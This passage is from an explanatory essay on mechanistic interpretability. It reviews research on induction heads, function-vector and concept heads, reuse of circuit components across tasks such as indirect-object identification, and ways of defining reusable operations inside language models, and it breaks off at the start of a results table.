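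Both accounts could be right at different levels of description. The networks may share a general strategy but differ in how they combine two points on a circle, which would fit the weak version of universality. But agreement becomes easier to find as descriptions become more abstract. At the most abstract level, any two accurate networks count as using the same algorithm because both do modular addition.

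### Testing whether two explanations are equivalent

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a way to compare two networks' algorithms without first describing either one. They treat two explanations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. They argue that any useful definition of equivalence must depend, as theirs does, on a chosen level of detail.

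The test starts by making variants of each network. Researchers change components that play no part in the behaviour, so that the explanation should still hold. They then check whether a network's activations are closer to those of its own variants than to those of the other network. If the two networks use the same algorithm, neither should be consistently closer. If $s$ is the number of times a network's own variant is at least as close, and each of $n$ rounds makes one comparison in each direction, the score is

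$$1-\left|\frac{s}{n}-1\right|$$

Ten rounds give 20 comparisons. The score is 1 if the network's own variant is closer in 10 of them and 0 if it is closer in all 20.

Sun and Toneva checked this on networks whose procedures they knew. They wrote six procedures for deciding whether a list is a reordering of the numbers 1 to 10, turned each into a transformer and made 100 variants of each. Four procedures sorted the list and two looked for duplicates by counting. Pairs of networks with the same procedure scored high. Pairs with different sorting procedures averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting and one counting network averaged 0.01, so the scores also reflected how similar the procedures were.

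They then tried it on language models that had to identify who receives something in a sentence. Models from the same family scored 0.73 and 0.92 on average, while GPT-2 and Pythia models scored 0.13 against each other, consistent with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. If the method holds up, researchers could explain a small model and apply the explanation to a large one. But they would first need to know which components matter in each model to make the variants, and the test can only detect similarities that survive a linear transformation.

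### What would universality give each view?

For the enumeration view, universality would mostly save work, because researchers could reuse entries from one model's catalogue in the next. Gurnee and colleagues argue that if low-level details differ in every model, it makes less sense to spend much human effort on them and more sense to build automated methods that track high-level properties.

But even a large overlap wouldn't make the new model's list of features complete, and auditors often want to find the differences between models, such as the political latents in Llama and Qwen. Two dictionaries for the same model may also agree on fewer than half of their entries, so a failed match between two models could reflect a difference between the models or between the autoencoders.

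The primitives view requires less agreement between models, because it could hold even if no two models shared a single direction, provided they carried out the same operations. The dispute over modular addition shows how hard it can be to tell whether they do. Finding an operation in many models, as with induction heads, wouldn't show that the library of primitives is small. That would also require evidence that each model uses the operation for many things.

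## What do induction heads show about reusable mechanisms?

The induction heads that Elhage and colleagues found in two-layer transformers continue sequences that have occurred before. If a text contains "Dursley" and "Durs" appears later, such a head makes the model more likely to predict "ley". Induction is perhaps the strongest candidate for a primitive among the mechanisms researchers have found in language models, because almost every text contains repetition and one short procedure can exploit all of it.

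### How two heads continue a pattern

Each of an attention head's two sets of weights is a product of two matrices. If $x_i$ is the residual stream vector at the current token and $x_j$ is the vector at an earlier one, the head gives the earlier token the score

$$s_{ij} = x_i^{T}\,W_Q^{T}W_K\,x_j$$

The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights $a_{ij}$ that add up to one, and the head adds the following to the current token's vector:

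$$\sum_j a_{ij}\,W_O W_V\,x_j$$

$W_Q^{T}W_K$ is the query-key matrix, which controls where the head attends. $W_O W_V$ is the output-value matrix, which controls what it copies.

Induction takes two heads in different layers. Suppose the text is A B … A, and $e_A$ and $e_B$ are the vectors that encode the two tokens. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one before it. At B's position it copies information about A, so the vector there changes from $e_B$ to $e_B + Pe_A$, where $P$ is this head's output-value matrix. The added term records which token came before B.

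At the second A, the induction head compares the current token with every earlier position. If $M$ is its query-key matrix, B's position gets the score

$$e_A^{T}M(e_B + Pe_A) = e_A^{T}Me_B + e_A^{T}MPe_A$$

Training has made the last term large when the marked token matches the current token, and small otherwise. The head therefore attends to B, whatever B is. Its output-value matrix then copies B to the current position, which raises the probability of B as the next token.

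The product $MP$ combines the two heads. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because the earlier head changes the "key" ($W_K x_j$) that the later head compares with the current token. In the text A B C A, if a match adds 5 to a position's score and everything else scores 0, B gets $e^5/(e^5+3)$, or 98%, of the head's attention. If a match adds only 1, B's share falls to 48% and the other three positions split the rest equally.

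One layer isn't enough to form an induction head. A head in the first layer scores an earlier token using only that token and the current one, so it can't use what came before the earlier token. One-layer models therefore copy more crudely, by attending to earlier tokens that often follow the current token in ordinary text.

Elhage and colleagues checked their account in two ways. First, they measured how positive the eigenvalues of each head's matrices were, because the eigenvalues of a matrix that matches or copies tokens should be mostly positive. Every induction head they had identified scored near the maximum for both matching and copying. Second, they gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The heads still attended to the right places, although the model could hardly have learned the order of those tokens from its training data.

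### The case for induction in every transformer

In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier text without changing its weights. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads might account for most of this ability, even in large models. They described their evidence as preliminary and indirect.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (Olsson et al., 2022) studied 34 transformers, from one-layer models to a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters. It defined induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. An induction head attends to the token that followed the current token in the earlier copy, and makes the model more likely to predict that token next. The paper measured in-context learning as the model's loss on the 50th token of a text minus its loss on the 500th. The loss is $-\ln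 p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct token.

Early in training, this difference was below 0.15. Between roughly 2.5 billion and 5 billion tokens of training, it jumped to about 0.4 and stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the model gives the correct token about one and a half times as much probability late in a text as near the start. Induction heads formed in the same window. The change was large enough to produce a visible bump in the overall loss curve, whereas the effect of learning arithmetic, for instance, would be far too small to see. One-layer models did not form induction heads, and they showed neither the jump nor the bump.

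Induction heads and in-context learning emerge together during training, but that doesn't show that one causes the other, so Olsson and colleagues also intervened. They altered some models so that each head could mix a token's key with the key of the token before it. This change does the previous-token head's job, so one layer should be enough for induction. One-layer models with the change did acquire in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it earlier than usual. In small models, the researchers also switched off attention heads one at a time, in more than 50,000 tests. Nearly all the in-context learning in small attention-only models depended on induction heads.

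They didn't run these tests on their large models, where the cost would have been much higher. Their own ratings of the evidence reflect this:

| Claim | Small models, attention only | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

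For large models, Olsson and colleagues relied partly on examples. In the 13-billion-parameter model, one head copied random sequences and also helped with translation. When the same passage appeared in English, French and German, the head attended to the word in an earlier version that corresponded to the next word in the current one. Another head worked on lines that followed a few templates, such as a month followed by an animal, and put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the same template. They suggested that such heads perform a "fuzzy" version of induction, in which the current token only has to resemble an earlier one, and the predicted token resembles the one that followed it.

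"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also identifies a most worrying alternative explanation. Large models have many more heads than small ones, so other multi-head circuits could form in the same window of training and together contribute more to in-context learning than induction heads do. And because the measure of in-context learning stays flat after the jump, a different mechanism could take over later in training without visibly changing it.

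Induction heads are still unusually good evidence for a reusable operation. The rule fits in a sentence, it applies to tokens that the model has never seen together, and its emergence during training is visible in the loss. Other researchers have found the heads in models that Olsson and colleagues didn't train. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that the best induction head in each of eight small open models puts between 87% and 98% of its attention at the correct position on repeated random text, compared with about 1% for a random head.

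### Does the two-head account describe a real network?

In *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, tested the standard account on another two-layer attention-only model. The researchers selected tokens after which induction tends to be useful, and the model's loss at these points was 0.160. When they fed the induction heads an unrelated text, the loss rose by 0.053 to 0.213. They then fed the unrelated text only to the connections that the standard account treats as irrelevant. If the account were complete, the loss would have stayed at 0.160, but the heads kept only 35% of their 0.053 benefit.

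The account was most wrong about how the induction heads represent the current token. Three other heads in the first layer attend mainly to copies of the current token and change its vector in a predictable way. The induction heads depend on that change, and they also match on more than one previous token. A revised account with these details recovered 86% but was much longer.

Describing where the heads attend seems to work better than describing their wiring. Adam Scherlis, also of Redwood, replicated the original findings in comments published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. When he replaced a previous-token head's attention with exact attention to the previous token, he recovered 99% of the loss that the head accounted for. Replacing an induction head's attention with the simple A B … A rule recovered about 65%, and letting the rule match two tokens in a row added another 10%. These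 figures come from a different kind of test, so they aren't directly comparable with the 35%. But they suggest that a one-sentence rule can summarize what an induction head does fairly well even when it poorly describes how the network does it.

Copying may also depend on more than attention heads. In *Reading Without a Reader*, switching off the top induction head in a Pythia model with 70 million parameters lowered the copying score by 1.41, while switching off the MLP in the same layer lowered it by 2.16.

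### Which heads do few-shot learning?

Many people use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, which is narrower than a falling loss. In few-shot learning, a model gets a few worked examples, such as "hot: cold, tall: short", and has to complete a new one, such as "wet:". Copying what followed an earlier token can't supply the answer, "dry", because that word appears nowhere in the prompt.

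Other attention heads seem to represent the task. To find them, researchers average a head's output over many prompts for one task, such as giving antonyms. They then insert this average into a prompt whose example answers have been shuffled and measure how much more likely the correct answer becomes. The heads that increase this likelihood most are called function-vector heads. Adding their combined output to an unrelated prompt can make a model produce antonyms without any examples.

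In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. They took the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score. The two groups shared no heads in seven models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the other five. But the typical function-vector head scored higher on induction than at least 90% of all heads, so switching off heads with high induction scores can easily remove some of the function-vector mechanism too.

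To separate the effects of the two kinds of head, Yin and Steinhardt switched off induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads, and then did the reverse. In models with more than a billion parameters, losing the induction heads harmed few-shot accuracy about as much as losing random heads, while losing the function-vector heads harmed it badly. On the measure based on the 50th and 500th tokens, induction heads mattered more in all but the smallest models. Much of the disagreement with the 2022 paper therefore comes from the two meanings of in-context learning. Model size also matters, since in the smallest model both kinds of head had similar effects on few-shot accuracy. Yin and Steinhardt regard this as evidence against strong universality.

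Induction might still matter indirectly, as a stage in learning. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads and gradually lost that behaviour, while no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that models learn the simple mechanism first and use it to build the more complex one. They also consider whether function-vector heads always combine induction with something else, but this fits less well with their finding that function-vector heads with little induction behaviour are important too.

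Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested the idea that induction is a stepping stone by making it less useful during training. They trained a one-billion-parameter model and ignored its loss on any token it could have predicted by copying what followed an earlier occurrence of the previous token, which was 31.7% of the training tokens. The model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than an ordinary model's, and the sudden change early in training disappeared. Ignoring the same number of tokens at random had almost no effect on copying.

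The altered model could still learn from a few examples in the prompt. On 34 tasks that required producing an answer instead of copying one, such as naming the capital of Egypt after seeing two other countries with their capitals, the altered model averaged 19.5% and the ordinary one 20.6%. When the right answer never appeared among the examples, the altered model did better, averaging 22.1% against 15.1%, so some of the ordinary model's success had come from copying answers in the prompt. The altered model's score on the 2022 measure got worse during training, which suggests that this measure mostly tracks copying.

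The altered model still had some weaker induction heads, so the experiment doesn't show that function-vector heads can develop without any induction. A stricter version, which also ignored near-repetitions, cut random copying by 89%. That model did worse than the ordinary one on most of the standard tests where they clearly differed, but better on most of those that kept the answer out of the examples. The main comparison also relies on only one training run per model.

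The way engineers build a model can also change how much it depends on induction heads. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary 36-layer model with two alternatives. One started shallow and grew during training by duplicating its middle layers, and the other ran the same block of layers twice on every input. Switching off induction heads harmed few-shot learning and predictions late in a text more in both alternatives than in the ordinary model. In the grown model, most of the strong induction heads descended from heads that had learned induction before the duplication. The grown model therefore literally reuses a mechanism, but only because the training procedure copied it.

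### Copying meanings instead of tokens

The fuzzy version of induction has held up better than the claim about few-shot learning. Olsson and colleagues expected the same heads to do both literal and abstract copying, but in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found two largely separate sets of heads, one for each kind of copying, in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

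A word can consist of several tokens. "Waxwing", for instance, might be "w", "ax" and "wing". When a model has read the word once and meets "w" again, an ordinary induction head attends to "ax" and copies it. Feucht and colleagues looked for heads that copy the whole word. They took a prompt with a repeated sequence that ended in such a word and recorded each head's output just before the word's second appearance. They then inserted that output into a prompt with no repetition. If the output carried only the next token, it should make "w" more likely. If it carried the whole word, it should also make "ax" more likely one step later.

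Some heads, called concept induction heads, attended to the last token of a word, where earlier research suggests that models store its meaning. Switching them off made models worse at translating and at producing synonyms and antonyms, but not at copying nonsense. Switching off the token induction heads had the opposite effect. Models could still copy lists of English words after losing either set, because the other set can also do it. The separation was less clear in the Pythia model than in the other three.

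With 32 of their token induction heads switched off, models tended to paraphrase text they would otherwise have repeated exactly. For example, when asked to copy a short Python loop, Llama 3 wrote a one-line list comprehension that did the same thing. Someone who knew only that induction heads copy text would have expected the copying to fail, but might not have predicted that the meaning would survive.

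Concept heads and function-vector heads also do different jobs within one task. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of concept heads from a prompt that translated the Spanish word for "child" into Italian, and inserted them into a prompt that translated another word from Japanese into Chinese. The model produced the Chinese word for "child". When they made a similar insertion with function-vector heads, the word kept its meaning but appeared in the language that the first prompt translated into. So a translation seems to need one group of heads to supply the meaning and another to specify the language. The groups overlap, though, since the strongest concept head in each of the two Llama models was also the strongest function-vector head.

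### One primitive or a family?

For literal copying, "induction head" describes one operation with more than one implementation. Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a second circuit in GPT-2, whose residual stream includes information about each token's position. In this circuit, the earlier head works at the second A instead of at B. It attends to the first A and copies that token's position, say 17. The induction head adds one and attends to position 18, where B is. A catalogue of the wiring would list two circuits, but both implement the same primitive, which fits the weak form of universality.

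The operation itself also varies by degree, with strict copying at one end of the range. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that a two-layer induction circuit can blend predictions from contexts of different lengths. As in the numerical example above, the blend depends on how strongly a match affects the score. The circuit counts only what followed exact matches when this effect is very strong, but also uses shorter matches and each token's overall frequency in the text when it is weaker. Trained models used this blending.

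Induction also does not always stay in the same heads. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces induction heads to the training examples that produce them. It reports that in a model with 160 million parameters, some heads became weaker at induction while others became stronger, as if to compensate. In a model with 14 million parameters, the heads mostly changed in the same direction. Labelling one head in the larger model would have identified only the part performing induction at the time.

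Concept heads are harder to classify. They fit the general description, because they find an earlier match and fetch what came next. But the two kinds of head attend to different positions, carry different information and support different tasks, and a model can lose one kind and keep the abilities that depend on the other. If we classify primitives by what they do, these look like two related primitives. Function-vector heads fit the description more loosely. Feucht and colleagues note that another research team calls them "symbolic induction heads", on the grounds that they perform induction over abstract variables. More generally still, *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) points out that the induction circuit and the circuit for identifying indirect objects share a form, in which one head writes information and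 a later head reads it. We can learn very little about what either circuit computes from this shared motif.

We can shorten a library of primitives by making its entries vaguer. The rule "copy the token that followed the last occurrence of this one" gives a definite prediction for any text. The broader rule "find something similar and produce something similar to what came next" covers literal copying, translation and perhaps some few-shot learning, but we can't predict anything from it until we specify what the model treats as similar.

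### How much behaviour does the discovery predict?

The literal rule predicts specific successes and mistakes. Few other findings about the inside of a language model let anyone predict an error on a specific word. Olsson and colleagues compared a model's predictions on the opening of *Harry Potter* before and after induction heads formed. The model became much better at completing "Dursleys" once the name had appeared. It became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

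How widely the rule applies is harder to measure. In the training data that Şahin and colleagues used, it would give the right answer for nearly a third of tokens. That fraction overstates the contribution of induction heads, since a model can predict many repeated pairs, such as "of the", from general knowledge of English. It also counts only the tokens for which copying is right, and for the rest the literal rule gives the wrong answer or none.

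Induction also explains little of the difference between a weak model and a strong one. After the early jump, in-context learning on the 2022 measure was about the same in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters. The large model predicted every part of a text better, but it gained most of its advantage within the first ten tokens, where there is hardly anything to copy. Olsson and colleagues suggest that larger models may have learned more about the world and so need less information from the text.

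The fuzzy rule could apply to much more of a model's behaviour, but using it requires knowledge of the model's representations. To predict what a translation head will do with a French sentence, a researcher has to know which French and English words the model represents similarly. The head's procedure doesn't contain that information, so the researcher would have to get it from something much more like a list of features.

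## Do language models reuse the same operations across tasks?

Induction is one short procedure. A small library of operations could explain most of a model's behaviour only if longer procedures shared steps too. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) argue that if a model handles every task in its own way, a circuit for each task would leave researchers no better off than having the whole model. To test whether models do this, they took one of the best-understood circuits in a language model and looked for its parts in a second task.

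### How GPT-2 chooses a name

Given the text "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a bottle of milk to", GPT-2 Small favors "Mary" over "John" as the next word. It preferred the correct name in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences like this. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced most of this ability to 26 attention heads. Together, the heads find the names in the sentence, rule out any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

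At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record that the name is a repeat. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) pass this information to the end of the sentence, where it keeps name-mover heads from attending to either "John". Name-mover heads copy whatever name they attend to, so they output "Mary".

Wang and colleagues found these heads by path patching, working backwards from the model's output. They took a head's output on a sentence with three unrelated names, inserted it into the model's run on the original sentence, and let the change reach only certain later components. If the model's preference for "Mary" fell sharply, those components depended on that head.

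The researchers didn't expect two of the behaviors they found. Induction heads, instead of continuing a sequence, signal that "John" is repeated and where it first appeared. And when the researchers switched off the name-mover heads, backup heads that normally don't copy the name began to do so. The circuit failed the hardest tests of completeness, and it leaves out the MLPs, which GPT-2 needs to do the task.

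### The same heads in a second task

Merullo and colleagues used the larger GPT-2 Medium and first confirmed that it has a similar circuit. In their second task, the prompt lists objects on a table, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the model has to give the colour of the pencil. The sentences have little in common with those about John and Mary, but both tasks require the model to choose one of several words in the prompt.

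Of the 32 heads in the two circuits combined, 25 (78%) belonged to both. Both circuits detect a repeated word and use it to decide what to copy, and mostly the same mover heads do the copying. Between detection and copying, the circuits differ in how they use the repeated word. The model uses the repeated "John" to identify which name to avoid, but the repeated "pencil" to identify which object to look for. Three "content gatherer" heads pass on the information about the pencil. When the researchers stopped content gatherers from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about the same as guessing among the three colours.

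Even without this interference, GPT-2 Medium was right only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active, but they attended to all three colours, including the correct one. Merullo and colleagues therefore forced four heads to attend to the two wrong colours. Three were inhibition heads, and the fourth was a negative mover head, which lowers the probability of whatever it attends to. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. It rose to 81.5% when they changed only the inhibition heads and to 78.1% when they changed only the negative mover head.

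The rise in accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers had to know the right answer to make the heads attend to the wrong ones. The effect on later heads is more informative. Once the inhibition heads attended to the wrong colours, the mover heads attended to those colours less and contributed about three times as much to the correct answer. This is what we would expect from the circuit for names, so at least that part of the circuit works the same way on very different text.

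Merullo and colleagues concluded that it "may yet be possible" to explain the behaviour of large language models with a "relatively small number of interpretable task-general algorithmic building blocks" and components.

Their other comparisons support the caution. One task was to complete a sentence by giving a plausible end year for a war that began in 1732. Only three of the 18 components in that circuit also belonged to the circuit for names, and four belonged to the circuit for colours. In the circuit for naming a country's capital, four of the 16 components also appeared in both the names and colours circuits, and all four were mover heads, which deliver the answer. Tasks can therefore share an output step while doing everything before it differently. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) notes that the tasks it compares all end in yes or no, so the components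 they share may handle the answer and not the evidence. It advises against assuming that components will or won't be reused in a new setting.

Reuse of the same heads also became less common in larger models. Merullo and colleagues found that five of the ten most important heads for names were also among the ten most important for colours in GPT-2 Large, but none were in GPT-2 XL. Yet several of the XL heads that mattered for names performed the same operation in the colour task. Four copied what they attended to, and one suppressed it. Comparing only the positions of the top heads would miss this reuse.

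### Heads that change jobs

Heads can also change roles as a model trains. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Another head predicted the next item in a series, such as Friday after Thursday, but lost this ability near the end of training, just as a head in a later layer gained it. The model's performance stayed steady throughout.

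Tigges and colleagues tested whether the procedure had changed as well by measuring how much each step in the circuit for names depended on the expected kind of head. For example, they disrupted the S-inhibition heads' influence on the name movers and compared the effect with that of disrupting every earlier head. The expected heads' share of the effect stayed stable once the circuit had formed. It was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that act directly on the output. The larger models used much the same procedure, although their circuits included duplicate-token heads, which were absent from the 160-million-parameter model's circuit.

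A list of which head does what would therefore have gone out of date during training, while a description of the steps would have stayed roughly correct. But the researchers tested for a procedure they had already worked out, so they might have missed an extra step that developed alongside it. All the models also belong to one family, and the tasks were easy enough for small models. Tigges and colleagues expect that harder tasks may allow more varied algorithms.

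### Do circuits for simple operations combine?

If operations are reusable, simple ones should combine into complicated ones. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) tested this on a 58-million-parameter transformer they had trained to edit strings of symbols. It could perform ten operations, such as copying a string, reversing it or swapping its first and last symbols. For each operation, the researchers searched for the smallest set of activations that reproduced the model's output when they fixed all the others at their average values.

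The overlap between two circuits is the number of activations in both divided by the number in either. It was between 0.20 and 0.30 for most pairs, and between 0.36 and 0.42 among reversing, swapping and shifting, which all rearrange the string. Some overlap would occur by chance because the circuits are large. Two random selections the size of the largest circuit, which kept 39% of the activations, would have an overlap of about 0.24. The higher figures for the three related operations are therefore better evidence of reuse than the typical figure.

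The circuit for copying was the smallest, and the other circuits contained most of it. The circuit for repeating a string twice could also copy a string once, with 90% accuracy, but the copying circuit couldn't repeat a string twice. On the swapping task, the copying circuit scored 0.64 out of 1 for agreement with the full model, but only 0.01 on the symbols where copying and swapping give different results, so two circuits can look alike just because their tasks often have the same answer.

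The echo operation repeats only the last symbol, so A B C becomes A B C C. Neither the repeating circuit nor the reversing circuit could do this, but merging them into a circuit with the activations of both gave 78% accuracy. Merging the swapping and reversing circuits gave 33% accuracy at shifting. Merging also reduced accuracy at reversing strings, from up to 96% for the reversing circuit to 45% for the merged circuit.

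It isn't clear that the merged circuits combine operations. Repeating A B C and then reversing it gives C B A C B A, not the echo A B C C. The full model can already perform an echo, so a merged circuit, which contains more of the model, may recover that ability without building it from repeating and reversing. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that merging the circuits moves the activations towards a region where the model can perform the new task, and they describe their results as first steps.

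Whether a model learns reusable parts may depend on its training data and design. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) proposes that reuse develops when many sources in the data share a mechanism, as when programs in Python and C compute the same function. A small transformer trained on artificial data of this kind learned representations of function and language that could be recombined. A version with dense attention predicted the data about equally well but reused functions much less.

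### Does sharing a component mean sharing an operation?

A large overlap can also be misleading. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared circuits for six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and identifying indirect objects, in five models. When the circuits consisted of whole attention heads and MLPs, switching off a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than switching off another task's circuit. A second method of finding circuits gave a difference of 5.4 points.

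With the first method, circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, while circuits that the two methods found for the *same* task had an overlap of only 0.23. Much of the overlap between tasks came from MLPs, which seem to be needed for almost everything. By this standard, nearly any two tasks, including addition and Boolean logic, would appear to share most of their computation. The 78% overlap between names and colours is more meaningful, because the same researchers found far lower overlap when they compared other tasks.

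Circuits built from individual neurons were specific to their tasks but varied from one example to the next. The neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples typically made up about 4% of the circuit for any one example. Li and Subramani conclude that whole components are too coarse to isolate what is specific to a task, and that neurons are too fine to describe the task in general.

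A single head can also respond to different information when the task changes. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) gave models three facts about a small network, such as whether A links to B. They then asked either whether a path leads from A through B to C or whether A links directly to C. In one model, changing the question but not the facts more than doubled one head's influence on a later head.

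They also edited the early activations of Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B so that the models read the second fact even though the written instruction asked for the first. The same heads then responded to the second fact. When the researchers predicted how a change in one head would affect another, knowing which version of the task the model was doing reduced their error by 54% in Gemma but only 5% in Qwen.

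Whether the heads now perform a different operation depends on how we describe what they do. We could say they switch from one operation, "check whether A links to B", to another, "check whether B links to C", or that they apply a single operation, "check whichever fact the task requires", to different inputs. Mohapatra and Bassett show that a head's location isn't enough to predict its effects, but to decide whether its operation has changed, we need a way to separate the operation from its input.

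### Can a few reasoning steps describe a model's thinking?

Researchers can also start from what a model does and look for the corresponding activations. Lippl and colleagues, whose definition of an algorithmic primitive appeared earlier, recorded activations from Microsoft's Phi-4 while it solved multi-step problems. They sorted these into 50 clusters, labelled each cluster by reading the text the model was writing at those points, and then derived a vector from each.

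Adding these vectors changed the model's behaviour in roughly the expected ways. When Phi-4 had to plan a short route through several cities, a vector for choosing the nearest city increased the share of routes built that way by up to 56%. A vector for generating routes more than doubled the number of routes it tried. But the effects were not very specific, since the nearest-city vector also doubled the number of words about checking the answer.

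The clearest evidence of transfer comes from two simple operations, naming the first point on a path and naming the last. The researchers took a vector for each operation from a short exercise and added it while Phi-4 was planning a route. Each vector made the model mention the corresponding point more often, but not the other one. Transfer from competition mathematics is harder to interpret. Vectors with labels such as "spatial reasoning" and "plan final answer" made Phi-4 propose more routes, and more routes that went to the nearest city. They clearly influenced route planning, but it's less clear that they triggered the same operation in both tasks.

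Lippl and colleagues also added together two vectors, one that made a model pick the end of a path and one that made it pick the place with the higher reward. With both, Llama 3 8B found the path's end with the higher reward almost as well without worked examples as it normally did with them. This worked in only some of the models they tried. They acknowledge that their primitives might break down into smaller ones, and that how fine-grained they are depends on the number of clusters.

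Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, describe reasoning with an even shorter list. They averaged activations over each sentence written by nine "thinking" models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and trained very small sparse autoencoders on the averages. The lists they selected had between 5 and 15 latents, each representing a kind of reasoning step, such as checking a result.

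These lists were much more repeatable than the large dictionaries that Paulo and Belrose compared. Across five runs with different seeds, an average of 93.3% of the latents in a 15-latent list had a match. But the researchers chose short lists. They scored lists of five to 50 categories and picked sizes beyond which the scores improved little. They measured completeness by how confidently another language model could assign sentences to the categories. A list can score well on this measure without explaining how the model performs any of the steps.

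Venhoff and colleagues then tested whether a base model can already perform these steps before the extra reasoning training that turns it into a thinking model. They had the base model write the answer while the thinking model ran alongside it. Where the two models predicted different next tokens, the researchers used the thinking model's activations to determine which kind of step was due, then used a vector to steer the base model towards it.

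For thinking models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, steering the base model closed about 76% of the gap between the two models' mathematics scores. On a set of school-level problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model improved from 69.5% to 95.5%, close to the thinking model's 97.2%. The method steered only 5% to 12% of the tokens. In the two pairs of models tested, choosing the kind of step at random reduced the share of the gap closed from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. For thinking models trained to imitate another model's reasoning, the method closed only 11% of the gap.

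The results suggest that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform. They are weaker evidence that fifteen operations are enough for reasoning. "Check a result" can mean adding up a column of numbers in one problem and testing a proof in another, and after a vector starts the check, the base model must still do most of the checking. The lists also lean towards mathematics, and Venhoff and colleagues did not test the combined models on other subjects.

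### An operation defined by its effect

*Latent Assembly* makes the most direct attempt to separate an operation from its location. In it, Chen, Zhang and Feng (2026), in *Latent Assembly*, treat an operation as a rule that turns one internal state into another. Suppose $z$ is a compact description of what the model has worked out so far, such as which row of a table it has selected. The researchers fit a map $W$ that writes a chosen $z$ into the activations and a map $R$ that reads the resulting state at a later point. They write $z$ into a new prompt, let the model continue, and check whether

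$$R\big(T[W(z)]\big) \approx O(z)$$

where $T$ is the model's own computation between the two points and $O$ is the proposed rule. The rule has to hold for states and prompts that the researchers did not use to find it.

Two occurrences count as the same operation if they turn the same states into the same results. The difference between them is the average disagreement over the states tested:

$$d(O_1, O_2) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\,d\big(O_1(z), O_2(z)\big)\big]$$

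The layers and heads involved don't enter into it, so the occurrences can be in different places or even in different models.

Chen and colleagues first tested the method on transformers whose operations they knew, built with Tracr, a tool that converts a written program directly into a transformer's weights. Their programs rearranged lists, for instance by reversing them or shifting every item by two places. The programs contained 12 occurrences of six operations, and the method correctly classified all 66 pairs of occurrences as the same operation or different ones. Fitting one shared rule to a pair added no error when the operations were the same, but always added a substantial amount when they were different.

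A classifier that compared which attention heads were involved was right about only 33 of the 66 pairs. Three of the six operations occurred only once, so at most 12 pairs could have been true matches. Answering "different" every time would therefore have been right about at least 54 pairs.

Chen and colleagues designed the test to separate location from function. Some programs performed the same rearrangement by different routes, and similar circuitry could perform different rearrangements. The result therefore shows that shared heads can be a very poor guide to shared function, but not how often this happens in ordinary language models. The findings on GPT-2 XL and on Pythia's changing heads suggest that the problem also occurs outside artificial cases.

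### Alice, Bob and Lima

The next experiments used Qwen2.5-14B, Gemma-4-12B and Llama-3.1-8B, which are ordinary pretrained models. Each prompt contained a table of people with details such as their job and city. The model had to pick the first or last person and report one detail. Chen and colleagues divided this task into two operations. SELECT chooses a person's record, and LOAD retrieves a detail from it.

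To see what passes between them, the researchers moved an internal state from one prompt to another. The first prompt asked for Alice's job, and the answer was "doctor". The second had its own table, in which Alice was a lawyer living in Lima, and asked for Bob's city. They moved the state that came after the model selected Alice in the first prompt.

Qwen and Gemma output "Lima", Alice's city in the second table, every time, and Llama did so 83% of the time. The state had specified which record to read, while the second prompt supplied the request and the details. If the state had contained the finished answer, the models would have output "doctor", and if it had contained both Alice and the request for a job, they would have output "lawyer".

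The state also carried more information than a name. When a table contained two people with the same name, a transferred state identified the right one 91% of the time in Qwen and 96% in Gemma, whereas the name alone would give about 50%.

The researchers then replaced the models' own states with states predicted by their fitted rules. These are the results for tables of numbers in Qwen and tables of text in all three models:

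| Test | Qwen, numbers | Qwen, text | Gemma, text | Llama, text |
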